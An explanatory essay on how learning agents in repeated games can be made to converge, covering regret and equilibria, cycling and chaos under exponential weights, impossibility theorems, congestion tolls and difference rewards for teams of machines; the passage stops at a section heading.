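# Designing games and learning rules so that interacting AI agents converge

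## What convergence means for learning agents and why it often fails

Many systems now contain several programs that learn while they interact, such as those that bid in advertising auctions or set prices in online shops. Each program adjusts its behaviour in response to what it has earned, and each adjustment changes what the others can earn. Sometimes the programs settle into a steady pattern, but often they cycle or wander unpredictably. Research on designing such systems to settle draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on the theory of online learning, which studies a single learner in a changing environment.

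The basic model is a repeated game, in which a fixed set of players meets over many rounds. In each round, every player picks one action from its own list, and the combination of actions determines a numerical payoff for each player. Players may randomise using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A learning rule is a procedure a player uses to change its strategy in response to past payoffs. Whether play converges depends on how the strategies change over the long run when every player follows such a rule.

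### Equilibria and regret

The usual candidate for the point where learning settles is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, but a correlated equilibrium does not require this independence. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, on hearing its action, has a reason to choose a different one. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. Each player decides before hearing its action whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action, and no fixed action does better than following. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

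*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) distinguishes Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie gives both players −6. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks each action a third of the time, so a third of the rounds are ties and both players average −2. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator can raise that average to 0 by choosing evenly among the six combinations that are not ties and telling each player only their own action. A player told to play paper knows that the other was told rock or scissors with equal chance, so paper averages 0, while switching to either other action risks a tie and averages −2.5 or worse. If the mediator instead chooses evenly between just two combinations, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, following the advice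 still averages 0, and no fixed action chosen in advance does better. But a player told to play paper now knows that the other was told scissors and would gain by switching to rock, so this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

Regret connects these ideas to learning. After n rounds a player's average regret is

(1/n) × (total payoff of the best single action in hindsight − total payoff actually earned).

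A no-regret learner's average regret approaches zero over time, whatever the other players do. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more a player would have earned by replacing each action, every time they played it, with the best single substitute.

Hartline shows that players have no regret if and only if the observed frequencies of their joint actions form a coarse correlated equilibrium, and no swap regret if and only if those frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. For example, no regret and coarse correlated equilibrium both require that no player could have earned more by always playing one fixed action. So if every player uses a no-regret rule, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though not necessarily any single point in it. This result describes the whole record of play, not the players'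 current behavior.

### Three learning rules

Under best response, a player picks the action that would have earned the most against the others' latest actions, or against their whole history. This rule is natural but easy to exploit. In Hartline's example, two actions yield a payoff of 1 in alternate rounds, timed so that a player who always picks the action with the best record gets nothing. Sticking to either action would have yielded 1 in half the rounds. Any deterministic rule has this weakness, because an adversary can predict the next action and give it a payoff of 0.

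With exponential weights, the player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and picks each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the power of its total, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The learning rate ε controls how much each update changes these probabilities. With k actions and n rounds, setting ε to √(ln k / n) keeps expected average regret below 2√(ln k / n), which is less than 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. If ε stays fixed as the number of rounds grows, the bound levels off at about ε.

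Q-learning with softmax choice needs less information than exponential weights because it uses only the payoff of the action played. The player keeps an estimate Q for each action and, after playing an action, moves that action's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the payoff it received. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). A higher β, called the intensity of choice, makes the player favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly. Older payoffs count for less in the estimates, whereas exponential weights counts all past payoffs equally. With α and β fixed, vanishing regret is not guaranteed in general.

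### Matching pennies: the average settles and the play does not

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which these rules fail to converge. Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. If each player instead best-responds to the other's last move, play cycles through all four combinations forever.

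For exponential weights, let p and q be the probabilities with which Row and Column show heads, and suppose each player responds to the other's current probabilities. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, u = ln(p/(1 − p)) and v = ln(q/(1 − q)). Against Column's q, heads earns Row 2q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q, and Column's payoffs are the reverse. With learning rate η, each round gives

u → u + η(4q − 2)
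v → v + η(2 − 4p).

If Row leans towards heads, Column drifts towards tails. Once Column favours tails Row follows, and Column then turns back to heads.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, because the changes that Row's and Column's movements make to its logarithm cancel exactly. The product is largest, at 1/16, at the equilibrium and falls to zero at the edges of the strategy space. Play that starts in the interior but away from the equilibrium therefore follows a closed loop around it and never converges. Actual learning takes finite steps, which make play spiral outwards. The logarithm of the product is strictly concave in u and v, so a straight step along the tangent of a loop always lands outside the loop, and the product shrinks every round. Near the equilibrium, one lap takes about 2π/η rounds and multiplies the distance from the equilibrium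 by about e^(πη). At a learning rate of 0.1, a lap takes about 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37%; at 0.01, it takes about 628 rounds and increases the distance by 3%.

While p and q cycle, their averages converge to one half. Over one closed loop, u returns to its starting value, so the pushes 4q − 2 sum to zero and the average of q is exactly one half, as is the average of p. With finite steps, the argument relies on regret. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if both have small average regret, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium. If the learning rate shrinks suitably as the number of rounds grows, both averages approach one half.

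Average play may converge while the strategies in use do not. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the strategies themselves converge, and it matters when each day's behaviour is important, not just the yearly total. Averages and actual play can also differ in games other than matching pennies. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) collects earlier results in which strong guarantees about averages hold while the underlying play diverges, repeats itself or is formally chaotic. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies the continuous-time form of a wide family of no-regret rules that includes exponential weights. Under these rules, the only points that are stable and attract nearby play are strict Nash equilibria, in which any player who alone changed action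 would do worse. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium. Its profitable deviations form a cycle through all four outcomes, so the paper's theorem implies that no region smaller than the whole strategy space attracts play.

Agents can also converge to a bad outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, so learners reliably reach it and stay there. Pricing programs that settle at a high price have also converged, but their customers pay more.

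### What the impossibility theorems establish

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no rule in a large class of uncoupled learning rules converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates can depend on what the other players do but not on their payoff functions. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time whose direction of change depends only on the current strategies. It does not assume rationality, so it also applies to rules that ignore the player's own interests.

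One of their two proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability one half. Suppose an uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in this game and in all games close to it. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium shifts only in player 1's probability, because player 1's mixture is what keeps player 3 indifferent. At this new equilibrium, player 1's probability must stay constant. Player 1's updates don't depend on player 3's payoffs, so the probability must also stay constant at the same point in the original game, even though that point is not an equilibrium there. So if player 1 is pushed slightly away from one half while the others stay put, player 1 has no tendency to return. The same holds for players 2 and 3, so the matrix that describes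 motion near the original equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts, so no such rule can exist.

Hart and Mas-Colell describe the theorem's limits. Uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibria, and they reach Nash equilibria in some special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gains. They remark that coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the dynamics. Their follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that random experimentation together with recall of the last two rounds is enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium, one without randomisation, wherever one exists. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*,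 gave gradient-following learners extra memory variables. For any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, some rule of this kind converges from nearby starting points, but every such rule fails in some other game.

Milionis and colleagues dropped the uncoupled condition and allowed each update to use everything about the game, but still required the dynamics to be deterministic and memoryless. Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors with three actions per player, whose Nash equilibria form a closed ring of six segments. Because the ring has a hole and the space of strategies does not, they could use a topological tool called the Conley index to show that the ring cannot draw in every starting point in the required sense. Some play must end up elsewhere or leave an equilibrium it had reached. The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on coincidences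 among the payoffs that almost no game has. They also proved a result for approximate equilibria that does not depend on such coincidences. In a set of games of positive measure, no dynamics of this type converges even to strategies from which each player could gain at most ε by switching, for values of ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the exact impossibility theorem uses a very demanding definition of convergence, and that in every nondegenerate game some dynamics does converge. The simplest example is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But somebody must first find the equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for general games. The paper therefore looks for rules whose every step is quick to compute, even if they take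 many steps. If the straight-line rule had quick steps in all games, then P would equal PPAD, meaning that Nash equilibria would be easy to find. Quick steps for a second family of convergent rules would imply NP = RP, which theorists also doubt. For any convergent rule with a quickly computable measure of progress, they would imply PPAD = CLS, another doubted equality. These results extend the earlier impossibility to nondegenerate games and to weaker notions of convergence, but only for those kinds of rule and only on unproved assumptions. The paper conjectures that no rule with quick steps converges in all games unless P = PPAD, and gives reasons to expect that the standard style of proof will not settle the question.

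### Chaos in games drawn at random

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether trouble is common. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested this on two-player games with 50 actions each and payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. One parameter, Γ, set how far the players' interests clashed, from −1 for a zero-sum game to 0 for unrelated payoffs. Both players chose by softmax over scores that they updated as

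new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

This rule closely resembles softmax Q-learning, except that it updates every action's score each round. When α is zero, nothing fades and the rule becomes exponential weights.

Learning converged when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. When memory was long and the players' payoffs were unrelated, it typically ran into cycles or chaos. In the most irregular runs, a player could favour an action for a while and then almost abandon it, playing it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs fluctuated in bursts separated by calm stretches, much like prices in financial markets. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that works from past data, because the dynamics have so many degrees of freedom that a learner has nothing to extrapolate from. Their simulations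 use only one learning rule, and they make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it.

Convergence becomes harder with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) simulated the same rule with two, three, four and five players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively so that the payoff tables would fit in a computer's memory. They used 500 random starting points for each setting and up to 500,000 steps per run. For larger numbers of players, they used a method from the physics of disordered materials to calculate the behaviour in the limit of very many actions. With unrelated payoffs, p players settle on a single fixed point only if the ratio α/β of forgetting to intensity of choice, in units scaled to the size of the game, exceeds √(e(p − 1)). The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a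 hundred. In two-player zero-sum games any forgetting is enough, but with three or more players even zero-sum games have a chaotic range. If interests are aligned, long memory produces many fixed points instead of chaos, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. The calculation matched the simulations well for two players with 50 actions but only roughly for five players with four, as expected of a formula that assumes infinitely many actions.

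These findings concern one family of rules, and learning in random games with many players is not chaotic under every rule. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games without ties in preference, with many players relative to the number of actions each one has. In every round, each player switches to its best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its last action. In all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have a pure Nash equilibrium, this uncoupled rule reaches one with certainty and then stays there. As the number of players grows, the share of random games with such an equilibrium approaches about 63%. The random pauses eventually let players move one at a time along a path to equilibrium, and such a path exists from almost every combination of actions in a typical game. The theorem does not limit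 how long this takes, and with many players it could take far too long to be useful.

### What a designer can change

The negative results concern all games at once, or games that nobody designed, whereas the operator of a road network or an auction house faces one game, or a narrow family, and writes part of its rules. This difference matters because Toonsi and Shamma prove that every learning rule they consider fails in some game, but that for a given game with an equilibrium of the right kind, some rule works. If the designer will accept a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, uncoupled learners can reach one without any help.

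A designer can help agents converge in three ways. The first is to change the game's payoffs, through tolls, prices or reward functions, until ordinary learners settle. This requires authority over the payoffs and some knowledge of what the players want. The second is to add a mediator, a third party that observes play and may advise agents, pay them, or act for those who delegate to it. A mediator can supply the coordination that uncoupled learners lack, provided that it observes enough and the agents have a reason to cooperate with it. The third is to choose the learning rule, which a designer can do when it writes or certifies the agents' software, for instance by adding a term that damps cycles. The rule helps only as long as the agents keep using it.

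Designers who change a game's payoffs need to do more than rank the outcomes in the right order. Abbadi and colleagues built a three-player game with a group of outcomes that no player ever gains by leaving, and showed that learners who start close to the group can still drift away from it. Whether they drift depends on the sizes of the payoffs, so two reward schemes that rank every outcome identically can lead the same learners to different outcomes.

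## Road tolls that give drivers' choices a common potential

Drivers choose routes every day, learn from the delays they meet, and slow one another down. A toll can make each driver pay for the delay they cause to others. With the right toll, any driver who switches to a route with a lower combined burden of delay and toll also reduces the total delay for all drivers. This makes route choice a potential game, with total delay as the potential, so gradual adjustment leads towards the best pattern of traffic. The argument fails if drivers adjust too sharply.

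### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory of potential games in 1996. Drivers want low costs, so it is simplest to state the definition in terms of costs. A game is an exact potential game if there is one function Φ of everyone's actions such that, whenever a single player changes action and the others stay put,

change in Φ = change in that player's own cost.

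In a finite potential game, players who improve one at a time must eventually stop. Each improving move lowers Φ, so play never repeats a combination of actions, and there are only finitely many combinations. Play stops at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. A game may have several such equilibria, and the order of moves can decide which one the players reach.

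Matching pennies has no potential. Each move in its cycle of best responses gains the mover 2, so the gains add up to 8, whereas the changes in a potential would have to cancel around the loop. Monderer and Shapley proved that loops like this one, in which two players alternate between two actions each, are the only ones that need checking. If the movers' changes cancel around all of them, the game has an exact potential. (Engineers who design teams of machines also measure how far a game departs from this condition.)

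### Rosenthal's potential for congestion games

In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and found a potential for all of them. In the notation of Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, it is

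Φ = sum over all roads e of [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(ℓ_e)],

where ℓ_e is the number of drivers on road e and c_e(j) is the delay on it with j drivers. A driver who leaves a road removes the last term of its sum, which is exactly the delay they had there. On joining another road, they add a last term equal to the delay they now have.

Suppose three drivers choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes with one driver, 20 with two and 30 with three, and road B, which always takes 25. If all three use A, Rosenthal's potential Φ is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. If one driver moves to B, that driver saves 5 minutes and Φ falls to 10 + 20 + 25 = 55. The other two now take 20 minutes each and have no reason to move. Total travel time is 65 minutes. A second driver moving to B would reduce the total to 60 but would lose 5 minutes. Drivers who choose for themselves lower Φ but don't necessarily minimize total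 travel time, because they ignore the delay they cause others.

### The two-road example

The standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads and so many drivers that each is a negligible share of the traffic. One road always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and drives for an hour.

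With a continuum of drivers, the sums in Rosenthal's formula become integrals, and the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1. Average travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2, when half the drivers take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

If the operator charges a toll worth x hours on the congestible road, each user's travel time and toll add up to 2x hours, so traffic balances when 2x = 1, with half the drivers on each road. The potential becomes x² + (1 − x), which is the average travel time. The toll does not count as a loss because the operator receives it. Each driver still gives up the equivalent of one hour, since those on the faster road pay a toll worth 30 minutes on top of their 30-minute trip. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth 15 minutes per driver when averaged over all drivers, so drivers are better off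 only if the operator returns it or spends it on something they want. Unlike payments that a mediator can phase out once learners reach an equilibrium, the toll has to stay, because without it the congestible road fills up again.

The untolled average is 4/3 of the best possible one. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports that this is the worst ratio possible when delay rises linearly with traffic, although steeper delay curves allow much larger ones. Actual losses may be smaller. The paper cites an estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for an upper bound on this ratio in Singapore. It also proves that, under certain conditions on the delay curves, the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, so tolls can help most at traffic levels in between.

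### Why the toll should track the load

A fixed toll of half an hour would also put half the drivers on each road, but the operator would have to know drivers' preferences in advance to set it correctly. If every driver prefers the one-hour road by the equivalent of 12 minutes, the best share on the congestible road is 40%. A toll equal to x still produces that share, because 2x = 0.8 at x = 0.4, whereas the fixed half-hour toll leaves only 30% of drivers there.

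William Sandholm developed this idea in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002). Drivers may differ in how much they like each route, and the planner cannot observe these preferences. An extra driver on a road with load x and delay c(x) adds three things to society's total cost: their own delay, their own private cost of using the road, and a total delay of x × c′(x) for the other users, where c′(x) is the slope of the delay curve. The driver already bears the first two. A toll equal to the third makes the driver's cost equal to what they add to the total, whatever their preferences. Total cost is then the potential, and the planner needs only the load and the delay curve to set the toll.

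Sandholm's result covers a broad class of learning processes. If drivers, on the whole, shift towards cheaper options and keep shifting as long as anyone could gain, total cost falls until traffic reaches the optimum. Drivers need not calculate a best response or all follow the same rule.

The result needs several assumptions. The planner must know how delay depends on load, observe current loads, and have the authority to charge for them. Drivers must respond to the current toll. Total delay on each road must rise ever more steeply with load, or traffic could settle into any of several patterns. Traffic must adjust gradually so that it follows the slope of the potential. Finally, drivers' private tastes may differ only in ways that do not depend on congestion, so an extra minute of delay must cost every driver the same amount of money.

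### Drivers who value time differently

The assumption of a common value of time is unrealistic. Suppose that on the same two roads, 20% of drivers value an hour at $60 and 80% value it at $10, for an average of $20. An operator who knows only the average charges $20 × x. All the $60 drivers use the congestible road, and $10 drivers join them until the load reaches one third. The average cost of travel time is then $11.11 per driver. It would be $10.40 if only the $60 drivers used that road. At that load of 20%, an extra driver imposes $12 worth of delay on the others, because they value their time highly, but the toll is only $4.

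So the correct toll depends on who is on the road as well as how many. A planner who knew both could again make total cost the potential, but total cost might now have several low points. With two identical roads, an even mix of drivers on both is worse than leaving one road emptier for people in a hurry. Either road can be the emptier one, so there are two optima. Learning still settles in these examples, but if the roads differ slightly, one optimum is worse than the other, and drivers who start near it can get stuck there.

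### What happens when drivers adjust too sharply

One-at-a-time improvement is a strong assumption. In the simplest example from Palaiopanos and colleagues, two drivers choose between two identical roads and start on the same one. Each sees that the other road is empty, so both move there, and the next day both move back. Each driver's reasoning would be right if the other stayed put. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about learning agents in general. An agent can treat the others as part of a fixed environment if they don't change, but not if everyone learns at once.

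Exponential weights can produce the same overshoot in the tolled two-road game. Suppose each driver takes the congestible road with probability x and updates daily at a fixed learning rate η per hour of cost. With the toll, this road costs 2x hours and the other costs 1, so

new odds of taking it = old odds × e^(−η(2x − 1)).

If 60% of drivers start on the congestible road, it costs 1.2 hours. At η = 5, the odds of taking it then fall from 1.5 to about 0.55, so only 36% take it the next day. That lowers its cost to 0.71 hours, and 70% take it the day after. The table gives the percentage of drivers on this road over six days at three learning rates.

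| η | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 36 | 70 | 24 | 81 | 16 | 85 |

At η = 5, traffic eventually alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5%. The average over days is still one half, so average flows would look perfect. But average travel time is about 53 minutes instead of 45, and it approaches 60 as η grows, which eliminates the toll's benefit.

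Close to the balance point, each day multiplies the gap by 1 − η/2. If the learning rate η is below 2, traffic approaches the balance from one side. Between 2 and 4 it overshoots by less each time, and above 4 it overshoots by more. Without a toll, the congestible road is always faster, and its share of traffic rises steadily to 100% at any learning rate. With a fixed half-hour toll, the gap shrinks as long as η is below 8. The load-tracking toll halves that limit to 4 because it doubles drivers' response to crowding.

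### Thresholds for cycles and chaos

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, worked out the general case of two roads with straight-line delays. Two numbers determine the behaviour. One is b, the share on the first road at equilibrium. The other, a, is the learning rate times the amount by which the cost gap between the roads changes when all the traffic moves from one to the other. The equilibrium is unstable if

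a > 2/(b(1 − b)).

The threshold is 8 for an even split, 9.5 for 70:30 and 22 for 90:10. With an even split, almost every starting point above the threshold leads to a two-day cycle. With any other split, the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke when *a* is large enough. This means it has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) also finds chaos at a large step size with one congestible road and one fixed-time road.

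Because a grows with the number of drivers, more traffic can destabilise a network even if nobody changes how they learn. Chotibut and colleagues therefore say that each network has a carrying capacity. They chose games whose equilibrium minimises total travel time, so equilibrium analysis predicts no loss. Average flows converge exactly to the equilibrium, but above capacity total travel time is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the optimum, where V is the variance of the share of drivers on the first road. With two identical roads, this factor approaches 2 as demand grows.

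Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that even two drivers can cycle on identical roads and behave chaotically when one road's delay is 1.4 times the other's. In the terms above, the first example has a = 10 with an even split, and the second has a = 24 with a 75:25 split, where the threshold is 10.7. Both require extreme learning rates. Each round, a road whose delay is one unit longer has its relative odds divided by e¹⁰ or e⁴⁰. Far smaller rates are enough in a large population where every extra driver adds a fixed delay.

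The problem also extends beyond exponential weights. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) studied rules that choose x to minimise total past cost, multiplied by the learning rate, plus a regularisation term r(x) that discourages extreme choices. For the family of terms they considered, the equilibrium is locally stable when a is below 2r″(b), where r″ is the second derivative. For an even split, this threshold is 8 with an entropy term, which gives exponential weights, and 16 with a logarithmic barrier.

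Local stability may not guarantee convergence from every starting point, though. Bielawski and colleagues constructed a rule with an equilibrium at b = 0.61 and a stability threshold of about 3.28. At a = 3.25, just below the threshold, traffic that starts near the equilibrium returns to it, but some other starting points lead to chaos. An operator who tested only small disturbances would miss the chaos. For exponential weights, local stability is enough, because below the threshold every starting point with some traffic on both roads leads to equilibrium.

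Steeper delay curves make the losses larger. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, consider two identical roads on which delay rises as the p-th power of traffic. Here a is approximately the learning rate times total demand to the power p. Exponential weights are stable if a is below 2^(p+1)/p. Above that, traffic falls into a two-day cycle whose total delay can approach 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times when p = 4. Doubling demand in that case also multiplies a by 16, so a learning rate that is stable on a quiet day can be far too high when traffic is heavier.

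### What a smaller step restores

A small enough step restores convergence because traffic then nearly follows the continuous path down the potential, but smaller steps also make convergence slower. In the tolled example, η = 0.5 closes a quarter of the remaining gap each day, while η = 0.05 closes only 2.5%. Piliouras and colleagues point out that the ideal step depends on total demand and the shape of the delay curve, which individual drivers do not know.

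Drivers may not choose a safe step by themselves. Bielawski and colleagues cite experimental and econometric studies in which people's learning rates were much higher than the standard regret guarantees allow. Variety among drivers does not guarantee stability either. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites earlier work in which complex behaviour persisted in two-road games when agents had different learning rates or adapted them over time. If learning rates shrink over time, regret eventually vanishes, but Chotibut and colleagues show that a large population can first go through an arbitrarily long period of inefficient chaos. If the population keeps growing as the rates shrink, that period may never end.

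Another remedy is to change the update formula. Exponential weights multiply the probability of an action with cost C by (1 − ε)^C. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that multiplying by 1 − εC instead makes the expected potential fall every round in any congestion game, even if players have different learning rates. Play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the rule's fixed points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability. In their example with identical roads, two drivers who each choose the first road with probability 0.6 move to 0.36 under the exponential formula and almost exactly to 0.5 under the linear one. The only restriction on ε is that 1 − εC must stay positive, so a player still needs an upper limit on costs. The result covers finitely many players, and applying it requires control over their software, which a toll operator usually lacks.

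### Tolls that change more slowly than drivers learn

An operator can at least control how quickly the toll moves. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, replace the instant load-tracking toll with a gradual one. For each road, the operator sets

new toll = (1 − β) × old toll + β × (current load × slope of the delay curve).

The last term is the same external cost as in Sandholm's toll. The operator can calculate it for each road from traffic counts and delay curves, without knowing which learning rule drivers use. Tolls and traffic can both stop changing at only one set of tolls. Each toll then equals the external cost at equilibrium, so traffic is optimal.

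The two-road example shows why β should be small. Suppose drivers settle completely between updates. A toll of p hours then leaves a share 1 − p on the congestible road, and the external cost is also 1 − p. With β = 1, a toll of 0 puts everyone on that road, so the next toll is 1 hour, which empties the road and returns the toll to 0. With β = 0.1, the toll goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and approaches one half. Because the toll is fixed between updates, the drivers also keep the higher stability limit of 8.

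Maheshwari and colleagues show that toll adjustment can stall if the operator instead moves tolls in whichever direction reduces total travel time. Suppose two roads each take x hours when a fraction x of drivers uses them, and their tolls differ by the equivalent of more than an hour of drivers' time. Everyone takes the road with the lower toll, and no one switches roads when either toll changes slightly. Since small changes don't affect total travel time, the operator stops adjusting, and all drivers spend an hour on a trip that could take half an hour. Under the external-cost rule, the toll on the crowded road rises and the toll on the empty one falls until each is equivalent to half an hour.

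The convergence theorem applies when drivers and the toll operator take ever smaller steps. Suppose that in each round drivers move a fraction γ of the way towards their new choice, and the operator moves the toll a fraction β of the way towards its new value. The sums of β and of γ over all rounds must be infinite, so that neither side stops too early, and the sums of their squares must be finite. The ratio β/γ must also shrink to zero. For example, in round k drivers could use k^(−0.6) and the operator k^(−0.9). By round 1,000, drivers would move 1.6% of the way and the toll 0.2%. The theorem also assumes that, under any fixed toll, the continuous-time version of the drivers' learning reaches equilibrium from every starting point.

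For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove only local convergence. Tolls and traffic must begin close enough to the optimum, the steps must be small from the start, and every cheapest route must carry some traffic at the optimum. Because the proof relies on shrinking steps, it also doesn't cover drivers who keep overreacting at a fixed rate. An operator chooses β, but it can influence γ only if it also runs the navigation software that drivers follow. Steps that shrink forever also can't keep up with permanent changes in demand, so a real operator would need to stop shrinking them at some point and accept some fluctuation.

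Operators who do not know what agents want could try to learn this while adjusting payments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, analyse a planner who observes noisy behaviour over many seasons and adds small random changes to the payments to reveal the agents' preferences. As these changes fade, behaviour converges to the social optimum, and both the average excess cost and the average net budget go to zero. Their model has quadratic costs and linear dynamics, and they simulate a cross-border pollution problem, not a road network. They assume that agents play the exact equilibrium in every season, so their guarantee does not cover agents who are still learning.

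## Reward functions for teams of machines

The owner of a fleet of robots, a sensor network or a wind farm can write every machine's reward from scratch, whereas a toll operator has to work with whatever drivers want. The aim is to make the team's result the game's potential function, so that any machine that raises its own reward also raises that result, and a simple formula does this. But the team can still settle on a mediocre arrangement, or never settle if all the machines change their actions at the same time.

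### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays each agent the team's result minus the result without that agent. If G(a) is the team's result under the joint action a, agent i receives

D_i(a) = G(a) − G(a without i).

The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does. So if agent i alone changes action,

change in D_i = change in G,

and G is an exact potential. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. The proof also works if the formula replaces the agent's action with any fixed default instead of removing the agent.

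Suppose two sensors can each watch one of two targets, worth 10 and 4, and a target counts once however many sensors watch it.

| Sensor 1 watches | Sensor 2 watches | Team result | Reward of sensor 1 | Reward of sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When both sensors watch the same target, each is redundant and would gain by moving to the other target. The gain is 4 if they are both on the better target and 10 if they are both on the worse one. Once they split up, a sensor that switched would earn nothing, so neither switches, and the team gets the best possible result.

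Rewarding every agent with the full team result would also make G the potential, but agents would find it harder to learn from. Suppose a site has 100 such pairs, and all the other sensors pick targets at random. Watching the better target raises a sensor's average reward by 3 under either scheme. If the reward is the total for the whole site, the other 99 pairs make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 41. The sensor then needs roughly 1,500 trials of each target before a gap of 3 exceeds twice its standard error. With difference rewards, the other pairs cancel out, and 13 trials of each are enough. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that subtracts an average over the agent's possible actions. This variant gives an even clearer signal but is harder to compute.

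The operator needs to know the formula for G and what every agent did. The calculation removes one agent from the record and leaves the rest unchanged, so the operator does not need to predict how the others would have reacted to that agent's absence. This is harder when an action affects other agents later, because the calculation must then remove everything the action influenced, which the operator may only be able to estimate.

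### A test on simulated data networks

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers. They compared them with shortest-path routing, which sends each packet along the route that looks best for that packet and ignores the effect on other packets. Shortest-path routing can lead to Braess's paradox, in which adding a link slows traffic for everyone.

In one lightly loaded network, adding a link cut the average cost per packet from about 55.5 to 31 under both shortest-path routing and difference rewards. At four times the load, the same link raised the cost from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer put the largest excess cost of shortest-path routing at 32%, although their figures for another network include a case of 41%.

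The shortest-path routers had up-to-date information about every load, which real routers lack. The learning routers also had help in the main tests, where a version with full knowledge of the network made about half of their decisions. Without that help, they did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network above and worse on a larger one. The rewards favored good routing, but the learners predicted them simply by looking up the most similar past situation, and learners that simple could not always route well unaided.

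### Rules that divide a fixed sum

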